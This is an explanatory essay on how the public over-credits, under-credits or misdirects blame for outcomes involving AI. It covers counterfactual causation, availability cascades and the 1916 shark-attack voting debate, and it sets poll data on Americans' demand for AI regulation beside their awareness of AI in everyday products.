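# When the public wrongly blames or credits AI, and what that does to demand for AI regulation

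## What it means to blame AI wrongly

People now commonly blame artificial intelligence (AI) for layoffs, high electricity bills, deleted social media posts and accidents. They are often right that AI played a part, but sometimes they give it a part that the evidence does not support, and sometimes they overlook it in events where it mattered. A *misattribution* is a belief about AI's part in an outcome that departs clearly from the best available evidence. Misattributions matter for regulation because most Americans want stricter government rules on AI, and some of them have a particular harm in mind. If AI did not cause that harm, a law about AI may do nothing to relieve it.

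In an invented case, an insurance company lays off a claims clerk and gives AI as the reason in her letter. This leaves at least four questions open, and people tend to answer them all at once.

A worker whose layoff letter names AI faces four separate questions. The first is whether the company used AI to process claims. Anyone with access to the office could probably find out in an afternoon, but the letter alone doesn't settle it, because employers have their own motives for naming AI. The second is whether she would have lost the job anyway. Answering that takes a *causal judgment*, a view of what brought the outcome about, and confirming that the company used AI isn't enough to make one. The third is who deserves the blame. She might say the executives who approved the cuts, the firm that sold them the software, or nobody. The fourth is what the government should do.

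A person can combine these answers in almost any way. The clerk may be sure that software replaced her, blame no one, and want the state to pay for retraining but not regulate AI. Her neighbor may think AI had nothing to do with her layoff and still want strict rules on AI because he worries about hackers. So correcting a false causal judgment need not change anyone's mind about policy. "AI is responsible for my layoff" can be a claim about causes or an accusation, and a survey question that uses the word "responsible" may collect both kinds of answer. Psychologists who ask people to divide blame among an AI system, its user and its maker are measuring the accusation.

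### Over-attribution, under-attribution and misdirected blame

*Over-attribution* means blaming or crediting AI for more of an outcome than the evidence supports. For example, a volunteer moderator reads a man's post on a neighborhood forum and removes it by hand, but the man tells his friends that an AI censored him.

*Under-attribution* means assigning AI a smaller role in an outcome than the evidence supports. For example, a job applicant might blame a careless recruiter for her rejection when screening software had ranked her résumé so low that the recruiter never opened it. Her mistake is reasonable, because nobody told her about the software. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that, in a summer 2026 survey of 5,154 American adults, 76% said employers should disclose when AI evaluates workers or applicants, and fewer than 6% disagreed.

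*Misdirected blame* means being right that AI was involved but holding the wrong party responsible. Suppose a lawyer files a brief full of court cases that a chatbot made up, and the client blames only the chatbot's maker. The client has the facts right. But court rules make the lawyer who signs a brief responsible for its contents, so the client has failed to blame the person who had a duty to check them. Judging the blame misdirected depends on a rule as well as on evidence. Where no rule or settled custom assigns the duty, two people can agree on every fact and disagree about blame without either necessarily being mistaken.

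### The counterfactual test

The usual way to check a causal judgment is to compare what happened with what would have happened if AI had been absent and everything else had stayed the same. For a count of lost jobs:

AI's effect = jobs lost with AI − jobs lost without AI

Only the first number on the right is ever visible. Someone has to estimate the second, and most of the difficulty lies there.

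Under this test, the shares of several causes need not add up to 100%. Suppose the insurance company cut 100 clerks in a year when sales fell and new claims software arrived. The fall in sales alone would have led the company to cut 30 of them, and the software alone a different 20. The other 50 lost their jobs only because weak sales led managers to look for savings and the software let them run the department with fewer people. Without the software, the company would have cut 30 clerks, so the software made the difference for 70. Without the fall in sales, it would have cut 20, so sales made the difference for 80. The shares are therefore 70% and 80%, which add up to 150%.

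Without AI, 70% of these cuts would not have happened, and without the slump, 80% would not have. It is therefore a mistake to reject the claim that AI caused cuts by pointing to weak sales. People arguing about AI's effects make this mistake fairly often, because most people picture causes as slices of a pie chart, where a bigger slice for one cause means a smaller slice for the rest.

The sum can also be too low. If either cause alone would have led the company to cut the same 100 clerks, removing just one changes nothing, so the simple test attributes none of the cuts to either. Philosophers call this overdetermination, and it is a standard objection to the simple test. Here it is reasonable to say that each cause was sufficient, so a clerk who blamed the software would not be making an error worth correcting.

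"Without AI" could mean without AI in this office, without it at competing insurers that used it to lower their prices, or without the whole investment boom, in which a company might cut staff to free up money for AI projects that never touch the clerks' work. In that last case, AI spending caused the layoff even though no machine took over the clerks' tasks. Anyone who calls a belief about the layoff false therefore has to say which comparison they mean.

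### When the right answer is "unknown"

Researchers estimate the missing number by looking at similar offices that did not buy the software, or at the same office before it did. These estimates are averages over many people, with a margin of error, and they cannot show which individuals lost their jobs because of the software. Usually nobody knows the exact totals, but even an outsider who knew them in the example could tell the clerk only that there was a 70% chance she would have kept her job without the software.

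It is often unclear whether AI caused a particular layoff, accident or deleted post. A worker who says "I lost my job because of AI" on the basis of one letter has little evidence, but the belief is a misattribution only if other evidence clearly rules it out, such as records showing that the company never installed the software. The same standard applies to a commentator who says that AI played no part. Claims about totals, such as "AI caused most of last year's layoffs", are easier to judge because there is at least some data to check them against.

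The definition excludes forecasts because they concern outcomes that haven't happened yet. In an Associated Press interview published in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, said his main worry about AI was the loss of jobs, including his own, and described picturing self-driving trucks running day and night on Interstate 35. His fear may prove right or wrong, and his reasons may be good or bad, but he hasn't misread a past outcome. In the October 2026 poll reported in ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026), 65% of Americans saw a high risk that AI will eliminate many jobs. That is also a forecast, so a count of jobs already lost can't show that the public has its facts wrong.

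Some poll questions don't separate blame for harm AI has already done from worry about harm it might do. International Business Times' *Most U.S. Voters Want Stricter AI Rules* (2026) describes a Reuters/Ipsos poll of registered voters in which 84% called AI a threat to American workers, while 74% said so of competition from foreign workers, 73% of large corporations and 60% of illegal immigration. The word "threat" covers both present and possible harm, and the 84% presumably includes some voters who meant one and some who meant the other. The four figures add up to 291% because voters could name as many threats as they liked. A voter can consistently name both AI and large corporations, since large corporations buy AI.

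### What people mean by "AI"

A belief about AI's part in something also depends on what the believer counts as AI. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review of survey research mainly from North America and Europe, calls AI "a varied and shifting concept" and lists this among the basic obstacles to studying opinion about it. In current polls and related news stories, the word can refer to at least four things: chatbots, which most people now know first-hand; ranking algorithms, which pick the posts or videos a person sees first; simple scoring rules, which add up points for things like missed payments or past arrests and were in use long before chatbots; and data centers, the warehouses of computers that run AI as well as email, streaming video and much else.

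People can attribute too little or too much to AI, depending on what they take the term to mean. Someone who thinks of AI as chatbots will miss the ranking algorithm behind a news feed, while someone who associates data centers only with AI will blame it for the electricity used by everything else in the building. With scoring rules, it can be impossible to say whether someone has made an error. In the Rutgers survey, between 45% and 54% of respondents, depending on the decision, said that AI should have no role in choices such as hiring, loans and parole. Lenders have relied on credit scores for decades, but whether this counts as using AI depends on the definition, and the respondents probably did not share one.

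Using AI every day does not seem to make people much better at telling which claims about it are true. The Rutgers researchers asked people whether each of 12 statements about AI was accurate. The average score was 48%, about what guessing would produce if people had to choose one answer or the other. Daily users scored 49%, though 82% of them said they understood the basics of how AI works.

The overlap between AI and data centers also affects measures of policy opinion. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, 2026) reports a University of Southern California survey of 2,980 adults in October 2026, in which 76% said that the government does too little to regulate AI and 78% said the same of data centers. The two figures differ by no more than two points among Democrats (86% and 88%), Republicans (68% and 69%) and independents and others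 (72% and 73%). People may treat the two as a single issue, or they may be expressing distrust of the companies in both answers. In the survey, 71% said they do not trust big technology companies at all to act in society's interest on data centers. The percentages alone are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

### How much regulation Americans want

*Demand for regulation* covers anything people say or do in favor of government rules on AI, including poll answers, petitions and votes. Nearly all the available figures come from polls, and they depend a good deal on the question asked.

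The Associated Press and NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, polled 2,140 adults from a randomly sampled panel between September 24 and 28, 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% of them said AI is developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. The "too quickly" share was 76% among Democrats and 54% among Republicans. About 8 in 10 adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting American workers. Opinion on the pace of AI looks stable, since Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put the figure at 63% in February, with 16% choosing "not sure".

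Neither the question on pace nor the one on priorities measures support for new rules. Someone can think AI is moving too fast and trust Congress even less than the companies. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports answers to a more direct question. In October, 66% wanted more regulation of AI and 12% wanted less. Support for more regulation had risen six points since December 2025 and stood at 74% among Democrats, 61% among Republicans and 57% among people who say they love the technology.

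Support for regulation rises or falls with the wording of the question. When Quinnipiac University asked in late September about establishing "guardrails" for AI, 91% said that doing so was very or somewhat important for the country, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026). Few people are likely to oppose "guardrails". The Rutgers survey made people choose between strict regulation because of AI's risks and minimal regulation to promote innovation, and strict regulation won by 59% to 25%. (That survey used an online sample without random selection, so some of the gap may come from who answered.) In an earlier Gallup survey, 97% agreed that AI safety should be subject to rules, but only 54% said that the US government should write the rules for private companies. Results also depend on which options people are offered. For *The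 AI Safety Majority*, the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, asked voters to choose between pairs of positions. They preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and to a ban on more powerful systems by 66% to 21%. People who support "regulation" evidently disagree about which laws they want.

Judging by these numbers, roughly two-thirds of Americans want more regulation of AI than they have now, including majorities in both parties. Fewer consider it a priority. When Navigator Research asked people to pick the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on, 21% included AI, compared with 61% for inflation and the cost of living and 44% for jobs and the economy. AI's share had tripled in ten months, from 7% the previous December, but people who tell a pollster that AI needs more regulation may still vote entirely on the cost of living.

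## Three views of the public's mistakes about AI

Writers on AI policy disagree about which mistakes the public makes most often and how much they matter. Some think people blame AI for too much and lawmakers respond with bad rules (the *overreaction view*). Others think the bigger problem is that people fail to notice AI at all, or blame an employee who had little control over it (the *blind-spot view*). On the *precautionary view*, people want rules on AI mostly because of what it might do and who controls it, so their mistakes about past events matter less. Few writers hold any of these views in pure form. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein 1999) supplies the main theory behind the overreaction view but also contains good arguments for the other two.

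### The overreaction view

The economist Timur Kuran and the law professor Cass Sunstein start from the availability heuristic, the mental shortcut of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. For most public risks, people get those examples from others. Kuran and Sunstein describe how this can lead a whole society to a false belief, even if most of its members behave sensibly. They call the process an *availability cascade*.

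Widespread alarm about a risk usually begins with a striking event, such as a chemical spill. In one illustration, Ames seems to believe that a certain waste dump is dangerous. Barr has doubts but goes along with Ames. Cotton would have dismissed the idea if only one person believed it, but accepts it because two do. Douglas sees three worried people and accepts the claim without further thought, and Entin joins because all his friends agree. None of them has been foolish, since someone who knows nothing about waste dumps does well to listen to others. But Entin has counted his friends' four opinions as four pieces of evidence, when at most one of those friends had looked at any evidence.

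Small differences between people decide whether this happens. Suppose Ames becomes alarmed without seeing anyone else worried, Barr after seeing one worried person, Cotton after two, Douglas after three and Entin after four. All five end up alarmed. If Barr needs to see two worried people instead of one, only Ames becomes alarmed, even though the dump is just as dangerous.

People also say things to be liked. An official who privately thinks a chemical dump is harmless may give a worried speech so as not to look callous, and a resident with doubts may keep quiet to avoid having to defend a chemical company. Listeners can't easily tell feigned worry from real worry, so they count both as evidence of danger. Meanwhile, doubters become harder to find. Kuran and Sunstein imagine a resident of Love Canal, a neighborhood beside an old chemical dump in Niagara Falls, New York, who at first thinks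 her neighbors are overreacting. Over time she meets fewer people who agree with her and reads fewer skeptical articles, so she begins to wonder what she has missed and eventually joins in.

Then Congress holds hearings, newspapers cover them, and a law passes. The law can outlast the evidence for it, because anyone who later develops doubts faces the same pressure to keep quiet. Kuran and Sunstein think this happened after Love Canal, though others dispute their reading of the health evidence. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, in *Availability Cascades*, calls the theory the most important idea he has come across in 20 years.

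The insurance clerk's layoff letter could start a cascade of this kind. She posts it online, friends who know nothing about the company pass it on, a local station runs the story, and a state legislator reads the letter aloud at a hearing. By then, anyone who suggests that the company just had a bad year seems to be speaking for the company. Thousands of people may have heard about the case, but the only evidence is still one letter written by the company.

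Companies have a reason to write such letters. Lichtenberg's *AI layoffs are looking more and more like corporate fiction* (2026) reports that the research firm Oxford Economics suspects some employers of naming AI because it sounds better to investors than weak demand or past over-hiring. Peter Cappelli, a management professor at Wharton, told Lichtenberg that the announcements often express only a hope that AI will cover the work. Naming AI may not impress investors, however. TechNews' *「AI 降本」淪票房毒藥？* (2026) relays a CNBC report on 23 large American companies that announced AI-related layoffs. Shares fell afterwards at 56% of them, by 25% on average. These figures can't show that naming AI caused the falls, because companies in trouble are more likely to cut staff. Executives who believe that investors like to hear about AI will keep naming it, even if they are wrong.

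Politicians also find AI convenient to blame. Most voters already see it as a threat to workers, and a governor who blames software for layoffs doesn't have to discuss the state's economy. Kuran and Sunstein say that news outlets, because they want an audience, stress danger over safety and reuse what interest groups send them. Their example is news stories about suicide at Christmas. The suicide rate was not unusually high between Thanksgiving and New Year's, but crisis hotlines found it a good time to raise money, and reporters relied on the hotlines for information.

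Kuran and Sunstein call people who try to start cascades *availability entrepreneurs*. Some advocates of AI regulation are fairly open about doing something similar. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) describes a test of messages on 1,063 people. Messages about risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize them, and messages about human extinction had the least. The paper recommends stressing everyday concerns to create "policy demand" for rules on AI. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay on an online forum, presents opponents of data centers as potentially "strategically useful" allies, though it acknowledges that they are not protesting against AI in general. Campaigners can do this without saying anything false. If they choose examples for their effect on an audience, those examples become easier to recall than others, whatever the size of the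 risks. Businesses can use the same method. Kuran and Sunstein mention corporations that publicized enormous damages awards to win support for limits on lawsuits, and an AI company could publicize medical breakthroughs in the same way.

The usual proposed remedy is to delay regulation. In May 2023, Grady and Castro (2023), in *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution*, called the alarm over programs that generate text and images a "tech panic" and asked lawmakers to pause new legislation on these programs until the panic passed. The commentator Kevin Frazier (2026) argues more carefully in *Beware of panic policies*. He accepts that AI use has led to tragedies among young people and that some uses may deserve limits or even bans, but he wants lawmakers to weigh the drawbacks of their rules.

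One of Frazier's examples is a November 2001 proposal by the American Academy of Pediatrics that every infant on an airplane have a separate seat, instead of flying free on a parent's lap. The Federal Aviation Administration rejected the idea because some parents would drive rather than pay for another seat, and driving is much more dangerous. A group of pediatricians calculated that, even if nobody switched to driving and a seat cost only $20 per round trip, the rule would cost about $4.3 million for each year of life saved. Frazier worries that bans on AI tools could do similar harm by keeping children from tools that help them, at a time when psychiatrists are in short supply.

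### Sharks and the 1916 election

Mistaken blame is more likely to produce bad laws if politicians expect to lose votes over it. In *Statistics as If Politics Mattered*, Achen and Bartels (2018) defend well-known evidence that voters punished a president for something he could not control. In the summer of 1916, sharks killed four people off New Jersey, and resorts along the shore were three-quarters empty in high season. That November, President Woodrow Wilson's vote in four beach counties was about 3 percentage points lower than the pattern in the rest of the state would predict. Achen and Bartels conclude that voters in distress punish whoever is in office, often without a good reason. If so, an incumbent facing a wave of layoffs has a motive to act against whatever voters blame, even if it had little to do with the layoffs.

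Fowler and Hall (2016), in *Do Shark Attacks Influence Presidential Elections?*, collected data on all 97 fatal shark attacks recorded in the United States between 1872 and 2012. They estimated that an attack lowered the vote share of the president's party by half a percentage point in the county where it happened, an effect too small to distinguish from chance. They also found that the New Jersey result became smaller or less certain when they made other reasonable choices, such as using a different list of beach counties.

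In their most damaging test, Fowler and Hall compared coastal and inland counties in nearly 600 cases, each a presidential election in one state, where no shark attack had taken place. The "effect" was as large as New Jersey's in 32% of these cases and statistically significant in 27%. A reliable test would give a significant result only about 5% of the time when there is no effect.

Achen and Bartels replied that they had never claimed sharks sway elections in general. The 1916 attacks ruined businesses, and people explicitly blamed Wilson for not solving the problem, which they doubt was true of most other attacks. They also said it was unsurprising that coastal counties vote differently from inland ones. This last answer doesn't help them much, because if coastal counties often swing by three points for local reasons, a swing in four of them is weak evidence about sharks. They also complain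 that Fowler and Hall ignored their other evidence, notably that voters tended to punish incumbents after droughts and wet spells throughout the twentieth century. Research on the New Jersey case has continued, with *Beaches or Boarding?* (2026) appearing in American Politics Research in February 2026.

Voters who punished Wilson for the shark attacks may not have been irrational. Fowler and Hall mention the argument that a disaster shows voters how well an official prepares and responds. A voter who knew that Wilson didn't cause the attacks could still have disliked how he handled them, and a voter today could judge a governor's response to layoffs in the same way.

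The more useful part of Achen and Bartels's reply is that voters punish politicians for hardship only when somebody turns it into a political complaint. Achen and Bartels found no such punishment in two historical cases where nobody explicitly blamed the incumbents. This suggests that layoffs caused by AI would change few votes until a politician, a union or a newspaper blamed someone for them, rightly or wrongly.

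### The blind-spot view

A cascade depends on something people can see and talk about, and much of AI's influence is invisible. Kuran and Sunstein compare industrial waste dumps with deer. Collisions with deer killed 100 Americans in 1996, but most people think of deer as harmless because the news seldom covers these accidents. They call such mistakes "unavailability errors" and think these errors can lead to many deaths.

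People can reason well and still miss the effect of hiring software. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job and software rejects 900 of them, including 50 whom a recruiter would have interviewed. All 900 get the same email. Each has only about a 6% chance (50 in 900) of having been rejected because of the software, so each can sensibly assume that the result would have been the same without it. The 50 who lost an interview may therefore never complain. An investigator could identify them only with the company's records, and applicants who don't know that the software exists have no reason to ask for the records.

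Employers also choose when to mention AI. The insurance company that tells investors about its AI to look modern may say nothing about it to job applicants, who could sue if the software discriminates. The public would then hear about AI where it did little but not where it did a lot, so the same company would cause both over-attribution and under-attribution.

When people lose work and can't see why, they may blame a cause they already know, such as immigrants or foreign competition. Offshoring is easier to see than automation, because a factory that moves abroad leaves an empty building, while one that buys robots stays open with fewer workers. Politicians can also promise a border wall or a tariff more easily than they can persuade voters to give up cash machines. In 2016, American workers in jobs at higher risk of automation were more likely to oppose immigration and free trade, which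 suggests that some blamed the wrong cause. But that was before chatbots. In the 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll, more voters called AI a threat to American workers than said the same of foreign workers or illegal immigration, so people may now be less likely to overlook AI and blame these older causes instead.

People can also blame the person working most closely with an AI system. A claims adjuster who has to approve 200 software recommendations a day has a couple of minutes for each and signs them all. If one turns out badly, the customer will probably blame the adjuster. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", someone who absorbs the blame for a system they barely control.

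People who hold the blind-spot view worry that the public won't demand AI regulation when it doesn't recognize AI's role in a harm. An applicant who blames a careless recruiter when software rejected her won't demand audits of hiring software, and a worker who wrongly blames imports will ask for tariffs, which do nothing about automation. On this view, availability entrepreneurs can be useful. Kuran and Sunstein themselves write that such campaigns often do good by drawing attention to long-neglected problems.

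The blind-spot view is difficult to test because researchers can't count cases that nobody has noticed. Anyone can claim that hidden software caused a disappointing outcome, but showing that people miss AI's role requires records of where companies used it and what happened as a result.

### The precautionary view

Someone can want rules on AI without believing that it has harmed anybody yet, like the clerk's neighbor, who worries about hackers. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026), a survey in seven countries, found that support for regulation is higher among people who see AI as a high risk. *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* (Dreksler, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that 82% of American voters agreed in July 2023 that technology executives can't be trusted to regulate the AI industry themselves. In a British survey in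 May 2023, 64% expected robots and AI to destroy more jobs than they created, but only 14% worried about their own current job, so most of the pessimists were not thinking of harm to themselves.

But perceived risk can itself be based on mistakes. If a voter thinks AI is dangerous because she has heard a hundred stories about layoffs, half of them wrong, her support for regulation depends on those mistakes even if she never mentions layoffs to a pollster. The precautionary view is strongest where people have reasons to worry about AI that would still hold after their mistakes were corrected.

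Governments often regulate before anyone gets hurt. A drug company has to test a new drug before selling it, and nobody first has to show that the drug has killed someone. In simplified form, a rule is worth having if

p × r × L > C

where p is the chance of the harm without the rule, r is the share of that chance that the rule removes, L is the loss if the harm happens, and C is the cost of the rule. Suppose there is a 1% chance of an accident that would cost $10 billion, and a rule would halve that chance. The rule is worth up to $50 million, although the accident would probably never have happened anyway. Past accidents help people estimate p, but a new technology may not have had many, and if the damage would be permanent, waiting for more data is a poor plan.

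Some people would want rules even if p were tiny, because they object to a machine making certain decisions, such as those about parole, however accurate it is. Kuran and Sunstein defend such judgments. They write that even if regulating bicycles would save more lives than regulating coal-fired power plants, the government need not start with bicycles, since people may reasonably care about more than the number of lives saved. They add that these judgments should rest as far as possible on an accurate understanding of the facts.

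In *Precautions against What?*, Sunstein (2005) objects to precaution as a general principle. Every precaution creates risks of its own, so a government can't be cautious about everything. When the principle seems to give clear advice, it is often because people can easily picture one risk but not the others. The infant-seat proposal, for example, was meant to prevent injuries on planes but would have put more babies in cars. Similarly, a rule that delays a medical AI system protects some patients from its errors but deprives others of a correct diagnosis.

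A precautionary rule can survive this objection if C includes the harm that the rule itself would do. But then the case for it depends on the estimates. If the chance of the $10 billion accident is 0.1% rather than 1%, the rule is worth only $5 million, and few people can tell those two probabilities apart by intuition.

Even a reasonable wish for regulation gives legislators little guidance about which rules to adopt. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, note that state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, on subjects including deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings), biased decision-making systems and rogue AI. A voter who wants "more regulation of AI" could favor or oppose nearly any of these bills. Lundgren and Tallberg's respondents gave even the types of regulation they liked less a score above the midpoint of the scale.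 Choosing between bills requires some idea of what causes which harm, so a voter with good general reasons for wanting regulation can still support a bill that won't help.

### Where the views part

The three views differ on which way the public errs, whether blaming AI increases demand for regulation, whether that demand leads to laws, and whether correcting false beliefs helps.

The overreaction view implies that people mostly overestimate AI's role in events, while the blind-spot view implies that they mostly underestimate it. Both could be right about different outcomes, for instance if people blame AI for too many layoffs and too few rejected job applications. The two errors could average out to near zero and make the public look well informed, so it is better to check each outcome separately. The precautionary view doesn't depend on which error is more common.

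The three views divide differently on demand for regulation. The overreaction and blind-spot views both assume that blaming AI for a harm makes people want more regulation. False blame would then create unjustified demand, and people who overlooked AI's role would ask for too little. On the precautionary view, blame makes little difference. Ordinary polls can't settle this, because people who already dislike AI may both blame it and want rules on it. A *survey experiment* avoids this problem by showing randomly chosen groups different information, for example about what caused a round of layoffs, and comparing how much regulation each group wants.

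Demand for regulation may also fail to become law, or become a law few voters had in mind. Kuran and Sunstein fear that officials give in to public alarm too easily, and propose shielding civil servants from it. People who hold the blind-spot view expect lawmakers to act on the harms voters notice and neglect the rest. If the precautionary view is right, broad support may put AI on the agenda, but it leaves companies, advocates and legislators to argue over what the bills should contain.

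Kuran and Sunstein suggested correcting mistakes through a government website where people could look up the facts about various risks. This makes sense if better information would reduce unjustified demand for regulation. But if the blind-spot view is right, a campaign that told people only what AI had not done could make matters worse by reassuring them about systems they already overlook. And if the precautionary view is right, everyone could accept a correction without changing their position on policy.

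## What people believe AI controls

If the blind-spot view is right, people should overlook AI even in products they use every day. Polls since 2022 suggest that between about a third and two-thirds of Americans do, depending on how pollsters ask. The opposite mistake is also common. In one survey, 72% of Americans thought it at least somewhat likely that their devices listen to their conversations to choose advertisements, though nobody has shown that companies do this.

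### Noticing AI in everyday products

In December 2022, a few weeks after the release of ChatGPT, Pew Research Center quizzed 11,004 American adults about AI in daily life and published the results in *Public Awareness of Artificial Intelligence in Everyday Activities* (Kennedy, Tyson and Saks, 2023). Each of the six questions offered four options, one of which used AI, plus "not sure". For the customer service question, which also appears in Pew's *Test your awareness of artificial intelligence in everyday life*, the right answer was a chatbot, and the wrong answers included a page of frequently asked questions and a feedback survey.

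Most people recognized AI in fitness trackers (68%), customer service chatbots (65%), shopping recommendations (64%), cameras that recognize faces (62%) and playlist recommendations (57%). Spam filters were the least recognized, at 51%. While 30% of people got all six right, 31% got two or fewer. Among people with a postgraduate degree, 53% got all six right, compared with 14% of those with a high school education or less. Republicans and Democrats did about equally well.

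Some of the right answers were lucky guesses. If everyone who didn't know about spam filters had picked one of the four options at random, a score of 51% would mean that only about 35% knew (35% plus a quarter of the other 65%). Since people could also choose "not sure", the true figure is probably between 35% and 51%. Even that range may be too high, because the quiz told people that one of the four options used AI, a hint they don't get when reading email.

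In late 2024, Gallup and Telescope, an organization that works on the effects of new technology, asked 3,975 adults whether they had used an AI-enabled product in the past week (Gallup, 2025). 36% said yes, but 99% had used at least one of six products that Gallup counts as AI-enabled. The six included navigation apps, virtual assistants, streaming services and weather apps, according to beSpacific's *Americans Use AI in Everyday Products Without Realizing It*. Gallup concluded that almost two-thirds of Americans use AI without knowing it.

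The think tank Brookings later described the 36% as the share who realize that these products use AI, which isn't quite what Gallup measured. Someone may know that forecasters use AI and still not think of their weather app as an "AI-enabled product". The 99% also depends on Gallup's decision to count weather apps, since nearly everyone checks the weather. The survey shows that people and pollsters apply the word "AI" differently, but it can't show how many people would be surprised to learn how their apps work.

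People don't even agree on whether chatbots are AI. In *How Americans View AI Tools*, Gustafson, Goldberg and colleagues (October 2024) found that only 6 in 10 Americans counted chatbots, virtual assistants and talking humanoid robots as AI. They suggest that people may reserve the term for whatever machines can't do yet.

Deliberate use of AI was much higher in surveys from 2026. The National AI Opinion Monitor, the project behind the Rutgers survey, found that 72% of adults had used at least one major AI tool by the summer of 2026, up from 50% in November 2024. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports that in May, 65% had used a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) within the past week. Yet only 18% said that AI already heavily influenced their daily routine, while another 45% expected it to do so within five years. Someone who asked a chatbot for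 a single recipe that week would count as a user, but could reasonably say that AI did not heavily influence her routine.

People's answers to questions about AI probably depend on what they think of as AI. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports a February survey of 5,119 adults in which 29% named chatbots as the first technology they associate with AI. Another 8% named robots or science fiction, 3% search engines and 2% social media. In the same survey, 36% said they interact with AI at least several times a day, up from 27% in December 2022, and 34% said less often than several times a week. The increase could mean that people use AI more or that they notice it more. In the 2022 data, 44% of those with perfect scores on a quiz about recognizing AI reported interacting with it several times a day, compared with 12% of those with the lowest scores. Answers about how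 often people use AI therefore depend partly on whether they recognize it.

People are better at recognizing AI when a product labels it. Google and other search engines label the AI summaries above their results, and in Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), 60% of adults said they sometimes read these summaries, while 10% weren't sure. An earlier Pew study, *What Web Browsing Data Tells Us About How AI Appears Online* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2025), tracked people's browsing for a month and found that around six in ten had visited a search page with an AI summary. The two figures measure slightly different things, about a year apart, but they give no sign that many people see the summaries without realizing they're AI.

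Explaining what counts as AI also helps, at least by clarifying the definition. Pew told people that some thermostats use AI to learn heating patterns, named a brand, and then asked thermostat owners whether theirs did. Thirteen percent said yes. Asked similar questions, 27% of doorbell owners and 14% of vacuum owners said yes. Only 2% to 4% were unsure. Nobody inspected the devices, so we don't know whether the owners who gave a definite answer were right.

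These surveys support a modest version of the blind-spot view, in which people overlook AI that works in the background and has no label. They mostly cover products such as spam filters, where overlooking AI harms people much less than it does with hiring software.

Americans also disagree about how much AI can do by itself. In October 2025, Eom, Mackey and colleagues asked 2,519 adults whether systems that generate text and images "can only do what humans tell them to do" (*U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). About 42% agreed, 33% disagreed and the rest did neither. Only 22% thought such systems could make the right decisions without human supervision. Many people who worry about hidden control may therefore be thinking of a company that uses AI against them rather than a machine with its own plans.

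### Phones that listen

Segijn, Strycharz and colleagues (2025), in *My phone must be listening!*, surveyed 886 smartphone users in the United States, the Netherlands and Poland in spring 2023. The survey described a common experience, in which someone talks to a friend about a product and then sees an online ad for it. Respondents explained in their own words how this could happen and, on the next page, rated several explanations, including that a phone or other device had been listening.

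| Country | Rated listening at least somewhat likely | Mentioned listening unprompted |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 72% | about 43% |
| Netherlands | 56% | about 15% |
| Poland | 57% | about 22% |

The last column combines people who had had the experience, people who thought they might have, and people who only imagined it. Its figures are a little low because the researchers didn't count the many vague answers that hinted at listening. Even allowing for that, the listening explanation became much more popular once people saw it written down.

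People who thought their phones were probably listening didn't necessarily reject other explanations. On average, Americans rated three ordinary explanations slightly more likely than listening: that the conversation had made the ad more noticeable, that advertisers had data on their interests, and that they had searched or shopped for something similar. Most Americans think listening is a serious possibility, along with several others, but it is too strong to say that most believe it happens.

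A count of odd experiences is even weaker evidence of what people believe. The Hans India's *Privacy Fears Rise as Two in Three Indians Report Ads Triggered* describes a survey in which two-thirds reported ads after private conversations and 76% reported ads after discussing products by text message. People can report such a coincidence without believing that anyone was listening.

In 2018, a team at Northeastern University checked whether phone apps secretly record sound. They ran more than 17,000 Android apps on test phones and examined the data the apps sent out. They found no app secretly recording sound, though a few sent recordings or images of the screen to outside companies. The study could have missed some cases because a program operated the apps instead of a person, and an app that converted speech to text on the phone might have escaped notice. Twelve hours of compressed audio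 takes up about 130 megabytes, which would be hard to hide in a phone's data use, but the words spoken in that time might fill only a few hundred kilobytes as text, less than many photographs.

Phones have since become harder to misuse in this way. Since 2020, iPhones have shown an orange dot whenever an app uses the microphone, and Android phones got a similar indicator a year later. Advertisers also have little need for microphones, because they can buy records of what people search for, where they go and what they purchase. These records are cheaper to process than conversations and usually more informative.

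The best-known evidence that companies listen to people's conversations came from Cox Media Group, an American media and marketing firm that offered advertisers a service named "Active Listening". Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes a sales presentation in which the company claimed that smart devices capture "real-time intent data by listening to our conversations". Anyone who saw this when it became public had good reason to think that at least one company was listening.

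Cox Media Group's AI-based advertising service used no voice data, according to Quartz (2026). Cox and two smaller firms bought email lists from data brokers and resold them at higher prices. In May 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused the three firms of deceiving the businesses that bought the service. They agreed to pay $930,000, including $880,000 from Cox. The Desk's *FTC finalizes settlement with Cox Media over AI-based advertising product* (2026) reports that the settlement became final in August. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Fines Cox Media Group Over Deceptive Ad Targeting Claims* (2026) notes that, according to the FTC, the firms would still have broken the law if the service had worked as advertised.

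Like the insurance company that named AI in its clerk's layoff letter, Cox stood to gain by claiming to use impressive technology.

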